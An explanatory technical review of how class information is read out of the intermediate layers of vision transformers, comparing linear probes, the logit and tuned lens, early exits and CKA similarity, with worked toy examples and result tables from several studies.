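# Decoding class and concept information from the intermediate layers of vision transformers

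## Three ways to read a class from a middle layer

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that represents an image as a set of vectors, passes them through a stack of layers, and predicts the image's class from the last layer's output. Its designers intended only this final output to be used, but every earlier layer also produces vectors of the same size. Researchers decode these vectors by applying a simple function to them and checking whether it returns the right class. Repeating this at every layer shows how early an object becomes recognisable inside the network and whether an early answer persists to the last layer.

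Three functions are commonly used to read a class from a middle layer's vectors. On the same vectors, one can classify every image correctly while another performs at chance. A claim such as "the class is decodable at layer 6" therefore means little unless the reader knows which function was used.

### From pixels to a residual stream

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard design. The model cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch's pixels into a list of numbers, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a fixed-width vector called a patch token. ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, turns a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches into 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. The model then puts a class token (CLS) in front of the patch tokens. This is another vector of the same width,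 and its starting value is learned in training and is the same for every image. Finally, the model adds a learned position vector to each token to record where each patch was in the image.

The 197 tokens go through a series of blocks, twelve of them in ViT-Base. Write $z_{\ell-1}$ for all the tokens as they enter block $\ell$. The block makes two updates:

$$u_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))$$

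$$z_\ell = u_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(u_\ell))$$

Attn is self-attention, the only step that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes averages over all the tokens, weighted by how well they match that token. MLP is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. LN is LayerNorm, which rescales each token to a standard mean and spread.

Both updates add to what is already there. The running vector of a token is therefore a growing sum, which researchers call the residual stream. For the class token (superscript 0), the final state after all $L$ blocks equals the state after any earlier block $\ell$ plus whatever the later blocks contributed:

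$$z_L^0 = z_\ell^0 + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k^0$$

where $\Delta_k^0$ is the attention output plus the MLP output of block $k$. The class head, a linear map to one score (logit) per class, takes the normalised result:

$$s = W\,\mathrm{LN}(z_L^0) + b$$

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer during pre-training and replaced it with a single linear layer for fine-tuning, so this formula describes the fine-tuned model.

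The class token starts with no information about the image. Everything it later contains about the image arrives through attention, because the MLP never mixes tokens. In a 12-block ViT that classifies from the class token, the attention step of block 12 uses the patch tokens as block 11 left them. Block 12 then updates the patch tokens too, but no later attention step can carry those updates to the class token. Replacing the final patch outputs with noise would therefore not change the model's answer. In a model that uses global average pooling (GAP), the final patch tokens do affect the answer, because the model classifies from their mean.

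*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) describes a GAP model as the only one of its variants whose final MLP can influence the classification. That is true of the MLP's effect on patch tokens, but the class token passes through the same MLP on its way to the head, and that does affect the classification.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) argue in *Going deeper with Image Transformers* that the ordinary ViT uses the same weights for two conflicting tasks, guiding attention among the patches and preparing a summary for the classifier. Partly for this reason, they designed a model, CaiT, that first runs the patch tokens through ordinary blocks without a class token. It then freezes them and adds a class token that attends to them, typically for two layers. CaiT therefore uses all the patch outputs and gathers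 class information in a known place. In the plain ViT, the two tasks overlap across all the blocks, so researchers have to measure when each occurs.

### Probe, class head, early exit

A linear probe is a new classifier that a researcher fits to the activations of one layer while the network itself stays fixed. If $h_\ell$ stands for those activations (the class token, one patch token, or an average of several), the probe computes

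$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(V_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. The researcher learns the weights $V_\ell$ and offsets $c_\ell$ from labelled images, afresh for every layer. For one ViT-Base token and 1,000 classes that comes to 769,000 numbers per layer.

Layer probes go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied convolutional networks, the dominant type in computer vision before the ViT. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. A probe has its own adjustable parameters, but it must not disturb what it measures, so no training signal passes from it back into the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes, probe error fell from 94% after the first residual layer to 31% after the last, with almost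 no reversals.

Linear probes improve in deeper layers, even though those layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones. The data processing inequality states that if $Z$ is computed from $Y$ and $Y$ from $X$, then $Z$ cannot hold more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Alain and Bengio explain the improvement by distinguishing the amount of information from how easy it is to use. A photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal code still contains the lion, but nobody would recognize it quickly. A linear probe measures how well flat boundaries can separate the classes in a layer, and this separation can improve while the information shrinks.

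In a ViT, the inequality applies to all of a layer's tokens taken together. A single token can still gain information from one block to the next, and the class token must, because it starts with no information about the image. When a probe on the class token becomes more accurate with depth, the token may have gained new information from the patches, or information it already had may have become easier to decode, but the accuracy curve alone doesn't show which happened.

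The probe relies on the assumption that a linear boundary is appropriate and that there are enough labelled images to find it. It also needs a baseline, because high accuracy in an early layer may be due more to the probe and the ease of the task than to anything the network has learned. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%.

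The class-head projection avoids fitting anything. It takes the head that the model already has and applies it to a token from an intermediate block:

$$s_\ell = W\,\mathrm{LN}(z_\ell^0) + b$$

Given the sum for $z_L^0$ above, this projection is exactly the output the model would give if every block after $\ell$ added nothing to the class token. It assumes that the middle blocks already write class information along the directions that the final head responds to. Vilas and colleagues apply the same projection to patch tokens and convert the rank of the correct class into a class identifiability score, which has a maximum of 1. This requires a stronger assumption in a model that classifies from the class token, because the head was never applied to patch tokens during training.

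The idea comes from work on language models, where it is called the logit lens. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) applied GPT-2's final matrix, which turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into scores for 50,257 possible next tokens, to the output of every layer. The middle layers gave sensible guesses. For example, after "model with 175", they favoured "million", though the model's final prediction was a comma. The guesses gradually approached the final distribution from layer to layer, and were often close to it long before the last one.

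The post also explains why the lens could have failed. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function without losing information, but the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not behave like that. Each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinate system, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible for ViTs, which share the additive structure, but they describe only a tendency.

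The logit lens worked less well on other language models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on one example text it gave no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. It also favoured some words, on average, far more than the final layer does. This bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

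Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and then applies the original head:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. The offset $b_\ell$ represents the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. Belrose and colleagues train both to reproduce the model's final output, including its wrong answers, so the tuned lens estimates the model's answer, whereas a probe trained on labels estimates the correct one. They list a smaller matrix among its advantages, since $A_\ell$ has 1,600 by 1,600 numbers in a model like the GPT-2 above, compared with 50,257 by 1,600 for a new probe. This saving mostly disappears with 1,000 image classes and a width of 768, so the training target is the better reason to use a tuned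 lens on a ViT.

An early exit has a practical purpose. It is a classifier attached to an intermediate block, together with a rule for stopping there. A simple rule uses confidence:

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : \max_c p_\ell(c) \ge \tau\}$$

The model outputs its prediction at the first exit where some class $c$ reaches the threshold probability $\tau$, and skips the remaining blocks. If no exit reaches the threshold, the model uses the last layer's prediction. This rule assumes that some inputs are easy enough to need only part of the network, and *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that correct answers on easy examples often emerge in early layers. The rule also assumes that more confident predictions are more likely to be correct, because a confident mistake at an early exit makes the model skip the later blocks that might have corrected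 it.

An exit trained on top of a fixed network is a linear probe with a stopping rule. Many early-exit systems instead train the exits and the network together, so the exits shape the layers they read. Belrose and colleagues note that exit methods that modify the training process are no use for analysing a model that is already trained. They also call the logit lens a form of "early exiting", a broader use of the term that is common in work on language models.

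### Whether to normalise before the head

The formula for the class-head projection has a LayerNorm in it, and published work does not agree about this. LayerNorm subtracts from a vector $x$ the mean $\mu$ of its own entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. Putting that into the head and collecting terms gives

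$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,W\big(\gamma \odot (x - \mu)\big) + (W\beta + b)$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. One part depends on the image and shrinks or grows with $\sigma$. The other is a fixed bonus or penalty for each class. Training tuned the balance between the two for vectors that had been through LayerNorm.

Skipping the LayerNorm has two effects. The first is that its gains and shifts are omitted, which can change the order of the classes. Merging them into $W$ and $b$ beforehand fixes this, but according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of transformers, LayerNorm folds into the neighbouring weights only "up to a variable scaling". The second effect comes from that missing scaling. If the class token is much shorter at an early block than at the last one, the fixed class bonuses outweigh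 the image-dependent part, and the same classes rank highest for every image. Even without bonuses, confidence changes. Logits of 1 and −1 give the leading class a probability of 88%, while a vector in the same direction at a fifth of the length gives logits of 0.2 and −0.2 and a probability of 60%. A stopping rule with a threshold of 80% would accept the first prediction but not the second.

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applies the final LayerNorm because the output matrix was trained on normalised vectors. Belrose and colleagues also apply it. nostalgebraist normalised but left out the learned gain and shift. *LLM Microscope* (2025) writes the logit lens as the product of the matrix and the hidden state, with no LayerNorm. Among vision papers, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues,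 2026) describes feeding each layer's class token to the classifier head and does not mention LayerNorm. Vilas and colleagues also write the projection without it. But they write the model's real output the same way, and a standard ViT has a LayerNorm at that point, so their notation doesn't show whether they applied it. Two papers' results may differ only because they treat LayerNorm differently, most of all in the early blocks and wherever probabilities matter more than ranks.

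All this applies to networks that, like the ViT, normalise the input of each step but not the stream itself. In transformers that normalise the stream after every addition, one cannot simply drop the later blocks from the sum. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) handles this in a chess-playing network by setting the outputs of all later steps to zero while keeping their normalisations. ViT researchers rarely need to do this. Touvron and colleagues found that their training recipe did not converge with normalisation after the addition.

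### A signal in two dimensions

A toy model shows how the readouts can give different results. Suppose a token has only two numbers and there are two classes, A and B. After layer 6, the token is (0, 1) for every image of class A and (0, −1) for every image of class B. The class head uses only the first number, taking it as the score for A and its negative as the score for B. The example omits LayerNorm because, with two numbers, it would send both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). With 768 numbers, subtracting the mean removes only one direction of many.

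A probe trained at layer 6 separates the two points along the horizontal axis and classifies every image correctly. The head gives both classes a score of zero because the token encodes the class in a direction that the head does not use.

Layer 7 can then copy the signal to the first axis by adding (1, 0) to A and (−1, 0) to B. It can also move the signal there by adding (1, −1) to A and (−1, 1) to B, or erase the signal by adding (0, −1) to A and (0, 1) to B.

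| Token after | Class A | Class B | Probe from layer 6 | Newly trained probe | Class head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | all correct | all correct | tie |
| Layer 7, copy | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| Layer 7, move | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | tie | all correct | all correct |
| Layer 7, erase | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | tie | tie | tie |

Information persists when the old probe still works on the later layer, as it does after the copy. It has been re-encoded when the old probe fails but a newly trained one succeeds, as after the move. It is lost when no new readout can recover it. Training a new probe at every layer, which is the usual practice, gives 100% accuracy at every layer for both the copy and the move, so it does not distinguish persistence from re-encoding. The class head does not distinguish them either, because it goes from a tie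 to a perfect score in both cases. On a graph, this change looks like the moment of recognition, although the token contained the class all along.

These definitions can be hard to apply to actual measurements. If layer 7 had only added (0, 3) to every token, A would sit at (0, 4) and B at (0, 2), and the old probe, with its boundary at zero, would classify every token as A. This counts as re-encoding by the definition, but changing the probe's offset would undo it. "Lost" is even harder to establish. Suppose class A occupied the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square and class B the other two. No straight line separates them, so a new linear probe would fail even though the token identifies the class perfectly. A class that disappears from the class token may also still be present in the patch tokens, and a later attention step can copy it back. nostalgebraist describes something close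 to this in GPT-2. In a text that repeats a phrase ending in "plasma", the word appears in the lens only in the very last layers, so the model must have stored it somewhere the lens doesn't show.

A block can only add to the residual stream, so information stays on its original axis by default, and moving it requires a later block to cancel what was written there. Trained networks do cancel earlier writing. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) identified attention heads in a four-layer language model that consistently remove what earlier heads had written. Belrose and colleagues ran the old-probe test on a larger scale by training a tuned lens on one layer of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and applying it to the others. The lens worked almost as well on nearby layers, and its performance tended to fall as the layers' statistics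 diverged. In that model, at least, most re-encoding seems to be slow drift, with few clean moves from one axis to another.

The toy model also suggests caution about sudden jumps in readings through the head. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave four-option questions to four language models and read every layer with the logit lens. On a test of everyday knowledge, the Qwen model's accuracy was 26%, about chance, before layer 25 and 87% after it. They conclude that the model essentially selects its answer at that layer, and this may well be right. But the same jump would appear if earlier layers had already identified the right option by its content and layer 25 only converted that into the letter that the head reads out. A probe on layer 24 would help distinguish these two explanations.

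Gao and colleagues leave a similar question open for a ViT. After they fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred images, the correct class ranked first in the class-head projection at an earlier layer, on average, than in the original model. They interpret this as evidence that the class can be identified earlier in the fine-tuned model, but fine-tuning could also have aligned an existing signal more closely with the head.

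Layer 7 and every layer after it could also add nothing, leaving the token at (0, 1) or (0, −1) to the end. A probe would then be perfect at every depth, while the model's own predictions would be no better than chance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) places linear probes among the methods that observe a network without altering it, so a probe cannot detect that the model fails to use the signal. To find out whether the model uses a signal, researchers have to intervene on it, for example by activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes.

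## Linear probes on transformers trained with and without a class token

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, made the first detailed study of what can be decoded from each layer of a ViT. They trained linear probes at every depth, in models that classify from either a class token or the mean of the patch tokens. They also measured how similar the layers are and how much each block changes the tokens it receives. The probes show quite clearly where the class can be decoded. The similarity measurements are harder to interpret, because two layers can be almost identical by the usual measure even when only one of them contains the class.

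### Ten labelled images per class

The study covers four ViTs, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14, and two ResNets. The letter in a ViT's name gives its size (Base, Large or Huge) and the number gives the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/32 divides a 224×224-pixel image into 49 patches. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's in-house collection of about 300 million labelled images. Some were trained only on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images.

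The probes use ten training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Let $h_i$ be the activation vector that image $i$ produces at some layer, and let $t_i$ be a list of 1,000 targets, with 1 for the correct class and −1 for all the others. Leaving out the offset, the probe is the matrix $V$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert V h_i - t_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert V \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. This is regularised least-squares regression. It has an exact solution, so nobody needs to train the probe step by step. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

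The probe is trained on ten images per class, so a layer does well only if its classes are far enough apart for the probe to place the boundaries from so few examples. A probe trained on the full ImageNet training set, which has about 1,280 images per class, could find boundaries that this one misses. The accuracies are therefore best taken as a lower limit on what a linear readout could recover.

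### Single tokens and pooled tokens

The most informative comparison uses two versions of ViT-B/32, one with a class token and one that classifies by global average pooling (GAP) instead. Raghu and colleagues trained both with the same settings, except for a lower initial learning rate for the GAP model. When they probed each model through the vector its own classifier uses, the two performed very similarly.

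In the model trained with a class token, linear probes decoded the class as accurately from the mean of the tokens as from the class token until the last several layers. There the accuracy from the mean levelled off, while the accuracy from the class token kept rising. Raghu and colleagues conclude that the class token is crucial for gathering information late in the network.

Part of the plateau arises because the class token never receives the last block's updates to the patch tokens, so that block isn't trained to make them more informative. The blocks just before it are trained to make patch tokens useful to the class token's attention, but the tokens can be useful in this way even if their average doesn't separate the classes.

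Raghu and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each token position. The table gives the approximate range of accuracy across patch positions, read from the colour scales of their maps.

| Layer | Class-token model | GAP model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7–1.1% | 0.6–1.0% |
| 2 | 1.3–2.3% | 1.3–2.5% |
| 6 | 4–10% | 6–10% |
| 11 | 6–12% | 39–44% |
| 12 | 6–10% | 57–58% |

Up to the middle of the network, the two models are hard to tell apart. By the last layer, a patch token from the GAP model gives the right class at least five times as often as one from the class-token model. Position also stops mattering in the GAP model, where the range narrows to about one percentage point. The first token in that model is simply the top-left patch, a part of the photo that often contains only background. A probe on it did very poorly in the early layers but almost matched the mean of all the tokens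 at the end. (The paper's appendix describes the two panels of the graph for these comparisons in the wrong order. The main text and the legends have them right.)

The arithmetic of pooling makes this result less surprising. The class head is linear, so applying it to the mean of $n$ tokens is the same as applying it to each token and averaging the scores:

$$W\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(W z_i + b)$$

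During training, every token in the mean therefore receives the same correction, so a patch of sky is pushed towards "airliner" as much as a patch of wing. A few tokens with very high scores could still dominate the average, but the probes show that training led to more uniform scores across tokens, at least in this model.

Raghu and colleagues compared individual tokens in the final block with the input patches, using the similarity measure described below. In the class-token model, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the patch at their own position. This was much less true of the GAP model. A probe is unlikely to identify a dog from a token that mostly represents a patch of grass. Averaging all the patch tokens includes those that cover the dog, which would explain why probes on the class-token model work well with pooled tokens but badly with single ones.

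### The same comparison under six training objectives

All of this comes from models trained on labels. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) examined ViT-B/16 models trained with six different objectives. One model learned from class labels, and CLIP learned from captions. DINO and MoCo learned by matching different views of the same image. MAE and BEiT learned by filling in hidden parts of an image, which gives the class token no task of its own.

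To follow class information through the layers, they sorted 5,000 images from 50 classes into 50 clusters at each layer, without using the labels, and measured how much of each cluster belonged to a single class. For the class token, this purity rose with depth in every model except BEiT, where it fell in the last layers. Those layers have to reconstruct the hidden patches, so they probably work as a decoder. DINO and MoCo separated the classes in earlier layers than the other models.

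The results for pooled tokens were close to those of Raghu and colleagues. In five of the six models, averaged patch tokens were about as pure as the class token in layers 1 to 7 and less pure in the final layers. In the sixth, which was trained on class labels, the purity of the patch tokens rose earlier than that of the class token. Walmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the patch tokens gather more of the class information early on in that model.

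They also trained linear probes on the last layer (layer 8 for BEiT) using the whole ImageNet training set, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each entry of the vector to a standard mean and spread across images. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Class token | Mean of patches | Class token, normalised | Mean of patches, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 83.9 | 82.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
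| CLIP | 65.6 | 52.5 | 78.6 | 74.6 |
| DINO | 73.0 | 37.4 | 76.4 | 68.1 |
| MoCo | 74.3 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 68.6 |
| MAE | 49.5 | 52.0 | 59.3 | 59.9 |
| BEiT | 9.9 | 29.8 | 41.7 | 44.3 |

Probes on the class token are more accurate than probes on the patches in the four models whose objective acts on the class token, and less accurate in the other two. In the model trained on class labels, the difference is only about 1.5 points. This suggests that the plateau in pooled accuracy may be shallow when the probe has enough labels, although the models differ too much for a direct comparison. Walmer and colleagues' model has smaller patches and had already been trained on ImageNet's own labels.

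A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the probe is fitted. Batch normalisation raised the accuracy of the probe on DINO's patch tokens by 31 points and cut the class token's lead over them from 36 points to 8. Once training is over, batch normalisation is a fixed linear step that an ordinary linear probe could absorb into its own weights, so the same boundaries were available with and without it. The probe without normalisation scored lower because it had not found a good boundary after 20 passes through the data. The exact solution that Raghu and colleagues used avoids incomplete training, but the effect of its penalty on large weights still depends on how the activations are scaled.

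### Pretraining data and the middle layers

Raghu and colleagues also compared versions of ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 pretrained on JFT-300M with versions trained only on ImageNet. The JFT models gave much higher probe accuracy, even in the middle layers. The gap was about 30 percentage points, even though the ImageNet models had already trained on the 1,000 classes that the probe had to identify. Probes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small images, led to the same conclusion.

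It is less clear that the gap is specific to the middle layers. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet are weak models overall, so they would be expected to trail at most depths. Raghu and colleagues do report a specific difference in the earliest layers. After pretraining on JFT, some attention heads there attend mainly to nearby patches and others attend across the whole image. The large models trained only on ImageNet didn't learn the local heads. ViT-B/32 did learn them from ImageNet, and its final performance was similar with either dataset. This pattern suggests that missing local heads may contribute to the gap, but the study didn't test whether adding them to a large ImageNet model would improve its middle layers.

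With the same JFT pretraining, linear probes on intermediate layers were also much more accurate for the larger ViTs than for the ResNets. Early ResNet layers have fewer channels than late ones, which could put their probes at a disadvantage. Raghu and colleagues compensated by concatenating several regions of the feature map as input to the probe, but this made very little difference.

### Which tokens change, and where

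Freshly trained probes can't distinguish persistence from re-encoding. Raghu and colleagues approached the question of stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers without using labels. For each layer, one makes a table with a row and a column for every image, and fills it with the dot products between the images' activation vectors. The table records which images the layer treats as alike. After centring both tables, CKA treats each as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

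$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\langle K', L' \rangle}{\lVert K' \rVert \, \lVert L' \rVert}$$

$K'$ and $L'$ are the centred tables. The result is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Rotating all of a layer's vectors, or multiplying them by the same number, does not change CKA because it at most rescales the table.

In the ResNets, similarity fell into distinct stages, and early layers had little in common with late ones. The ViTs were much more uniform, with high similarity between low and high layers. An obvious candidate for the cause is the skip connection, the path that carries a token unchanged past the attention or MLP step before the block adds its update. Raghu and colleagues measured its influence with a ratio of lengths:

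$$r = \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert f(z) \rVert}$$

Here $z$ is the token on the skip connection and $f(z)$ is the update. A ratio of 10 means the update is a tenth as long as the token.

In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the class token had high ratios in the first half of the network and low ones in the second, while the patch tokens showed the reverse. The patch tokens therefore change mostly in the early blocks and the class token mostly in the late ones. This agrees with the probe results, in which the class token pulls ahead of the pooled patches in the late blocks.

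In the late layers, the largest changes to the class token came from the MLPs. Only attention moves information between tokens, so anything the class token gathers from the patches in these layers must arrive through the smaller attention updates. Much of the change is the MLPs transforming information the token already holds.

The length of an update is a crude guide to its content. Suppose tokens are pairs of numbers and the second number encodes the class. Adding (0, 1) to the token (3, 0) supplies the class, although the update is only a third as long as the token. The update (6, 2) is twice as long as the token (3, 1), but adding it triples the token's length without changing its direction. A readout that rescales vectors to a standard length would therefore give the same answer as before.

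The ratio for patch tokens does not hold in some newer models. In *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths of patch tokens in the self-supervised models DINOv2 and DINOv3 and in the supervised model DeiT-III. In DINOv3, the length grew 63-fold from the first layer to the last. In the late layers of both self-supervised models, the updates were longer than the tokens they were added to. Even so, all three models have groups of neighbouring layers whose outputs point in nearly the same direction. These results are compatible if the long updates point mostly in the same direction as the tokens.

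The late change in the class token seems better supported. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* that the class token changes direction sharply in late layers, while the patch tokens converge on a common direction. But training matters here too. Walmer and colleagues used CKA to compare the activations carried by the skip connection with the output of the attention step. In the models trained on labels or captions, the two became very different after a certain depth, while in DINO and MoCo they remained similar throughout.

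### High similarity without the class

A high CKA does not show that an object decoded at layer 6 is still represented at layer 12. Consider an example with four images, one for each combination of bright or dark with class A or class B. After layer 6, the first number in each token is 3 for a bright image and −3 for a dark one, and the second is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Layer 7 can then process these tokens in several ways.

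| What layer 7 does | Probe from layer 6 | Newly trained probe | CKA between the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two numbers | chance | all correct | 1 |
| Sets the class number to zero | chance | chance | 0.994 |
| Replaces brightness with an unrelated property of the same size | all correct | all correct | 0.012 |

Erasing the class completely hardly affects CKA, because brightness accounts for nine times as much of the variance and dominates both tables. Replacing brightness brings CKA close to zero, although the class is encoded exactly as before. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which brought CKA to the study of neural networks, shows that linear CKA is equivalent to an older measure that weights each direction by the variance it explains. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*,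 show that CKA can also be understood as the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers across a range of decoding tasks. Class identity is only one of those tasks, so CKA can be high even when the two layers' class readouts disagree.

Both kinds of mismatch appear in Raghu and colleagues' data. Probe accuracy in their ViTs rises greatly with depth, even across layers that are very similar by CKA. The opposite mismatch appeared when they trained new ViTs without any skip connections in one block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, which is good evidence that skip connections produce the uniform pattern in ordinary ViTs. Yet removing skip connections from a middle block reduced performance by only 4%, so nearly everything the model needed to identify the class must have passed through the block despite the very low CKA across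 it.

CKA also drifts towards its maximum when there are few samples and many dimensions, according to work cited in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026). This bias probably doesn't explain why the ViT layers looked alike, because Raghu and colleagues used an estimator designed to avoid it, drew 10,240 images for each calculation, and found no noticeable difference with 2,560.

The choice of measure matters more. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compares the layers of a small self-supervised ViT in two ways. Correlating the activations number by number gives less than 0.10 between block 12 and blocks 1 to 4. CKA between the initial patch embeddings and the final output is 0.58. The two measures mostly agree on which pairs of layers are more alike, but they give very different impressions of how much of the early layers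 survives in the later ones. A rotation lowers the number-by-number correlation but doesn't affect CKA. The correlation is probably the better guide to whether a probe trained on an earlier layer would still work on a later one, and it suggests that a probe from block 2 would do badly at block 12.

Jacobs and colleagues found the familiar groups of similar layers in many ViTs, but warn that similar outputs don't guarantee that layers perform the same function. They therefore swapped layers in DINOv2, and found that accuracy held when the layers came from the same group but the model collapsed when they came from different groups. They also trained small ViTs with stochastic depth, a common technique that randomly skips layers during training, and found that more skipping made the layers more similar. Some of the similarity in published models may therefore reflect how they were trained. Tomar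 and colleagues argue that small updates in a residual network produce such groups naturally, even if every layer does something different.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether particular information persists. Järve and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features, on the class token at each layer and at many points during training. They scored each feature in two ways. For the first score, they applied the features learned at one layer directly to another, like reusing an old probe. For the second, they learned new features at the other layer and looked for a match, like training a new probe. Comparing the two scores could separate persistence from re-encoding, but they kept only the higher one for each feature. Their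 maps can therefore show that a feature is still present at another layer, but not whether the model has moved it to a different direction.

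## Reading every layer through the model's own class head

Unlike a newly trained probe, the model's own class head can decode a class from a middle layer only if that layer already encodes the class in the form the model uses for its output. Vilas and colleagues applied the head to every token after every block in seven ViTs, including the patch tokens, which a standard ViT never passes to its head. By the last block, the head ranked the correct class first for more than half of the patch tokens in all seven models.

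### A score built from ranks

Vilas and colleagues call the head's weight matrix $E$. Each row belongs to one class, and its dot product with the token is that class's logit. They call the row a class prototype because the model scores a class by how well the final class token matches that row.

For each token, they sort the classes from the highest logit to the lowest. If the correct class is at index $k$, counting from 0, the token's class identifiability score is

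$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of classes. A token that ranks the correct class first scores 1. With 1,000 classes, a correct class at index 50 scores 0.95, although fifty wrong classes have higher logits.

A block can therefore have a high mean score but very low accuracy. If every token in a block scored 0.95, the mean would be nearly perfect, but no token would rank the correct class first. If instead 60% of the tokens ranked it first and the rest placed it at random, the mean would be only about 0.80, but the block would identify the correct class far more often.

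Random guessing gives a mean score of about 0.5, and with many thousands of tokens even a small rise above that is statistically significant. At a mean of 0.6, an average of 400 classes still rank above the correct one, so claims that class information appears "early" by this score can be based on a very weak signal. Vilas and colleagues also report the identifiability rate, the percentage of tokens with a score of exactly 1, which is easier to interpret.

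Gao and colleagues used a measure with different weaknesses, the first layer at which the correct class ranks first. They average it only over images where the correct class ranks first at some layer, so the averages for the original and fine-tuned models can cover different images. The measure also counts an early first-place ranking even if the next block reverses it.

### Seven models and their last block

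Vilas and colleagues' basic model is a ViT-B/16 with 12 blocks, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also use ViT-B/32, which has larger patches, and ViT-L/16, which has 24 blocks. A fourth model was fine-tuned on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and a fifth, MIIL, used a version of ImageNet-21k with better labels. The sixth, Refinement, has an extra module that aligns the intermediate tokens with the classes. The seventh is a ViT-B/16 that uses global average pooling (GAP).

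The images come from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet annotated to show which pixels belong to the labelled object. Vilas and colleagues drew five validation images at random from every class. The table gives percentages for the last block, along with each model's ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Patch tokens ranking the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
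| ViT-B/32 | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
| MIIL | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
| Refinement | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| GAP | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35 | – | – |

The CIFAR-100 figure isn't comparable with the others because that model chooses among only 100 classes. The Refinement model's high rate is unsurprising because its extra module is meant to make intermediate tokens readable as classes.

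GAP has the lowest rate, even though it is the only model whose head was trained on patch tokens. Its head was trained on their mean, which can give the right class even when many individual tokens give the wrong one. Suppose that, for an image of a dog, one token gives "dog" a logit of 3 and "car" 0, while another gives "dog" 2 and "car" 2.5. The second token ranks "car" first, but the mean logits are 2.5 for "dog" and 1.25 for "car".

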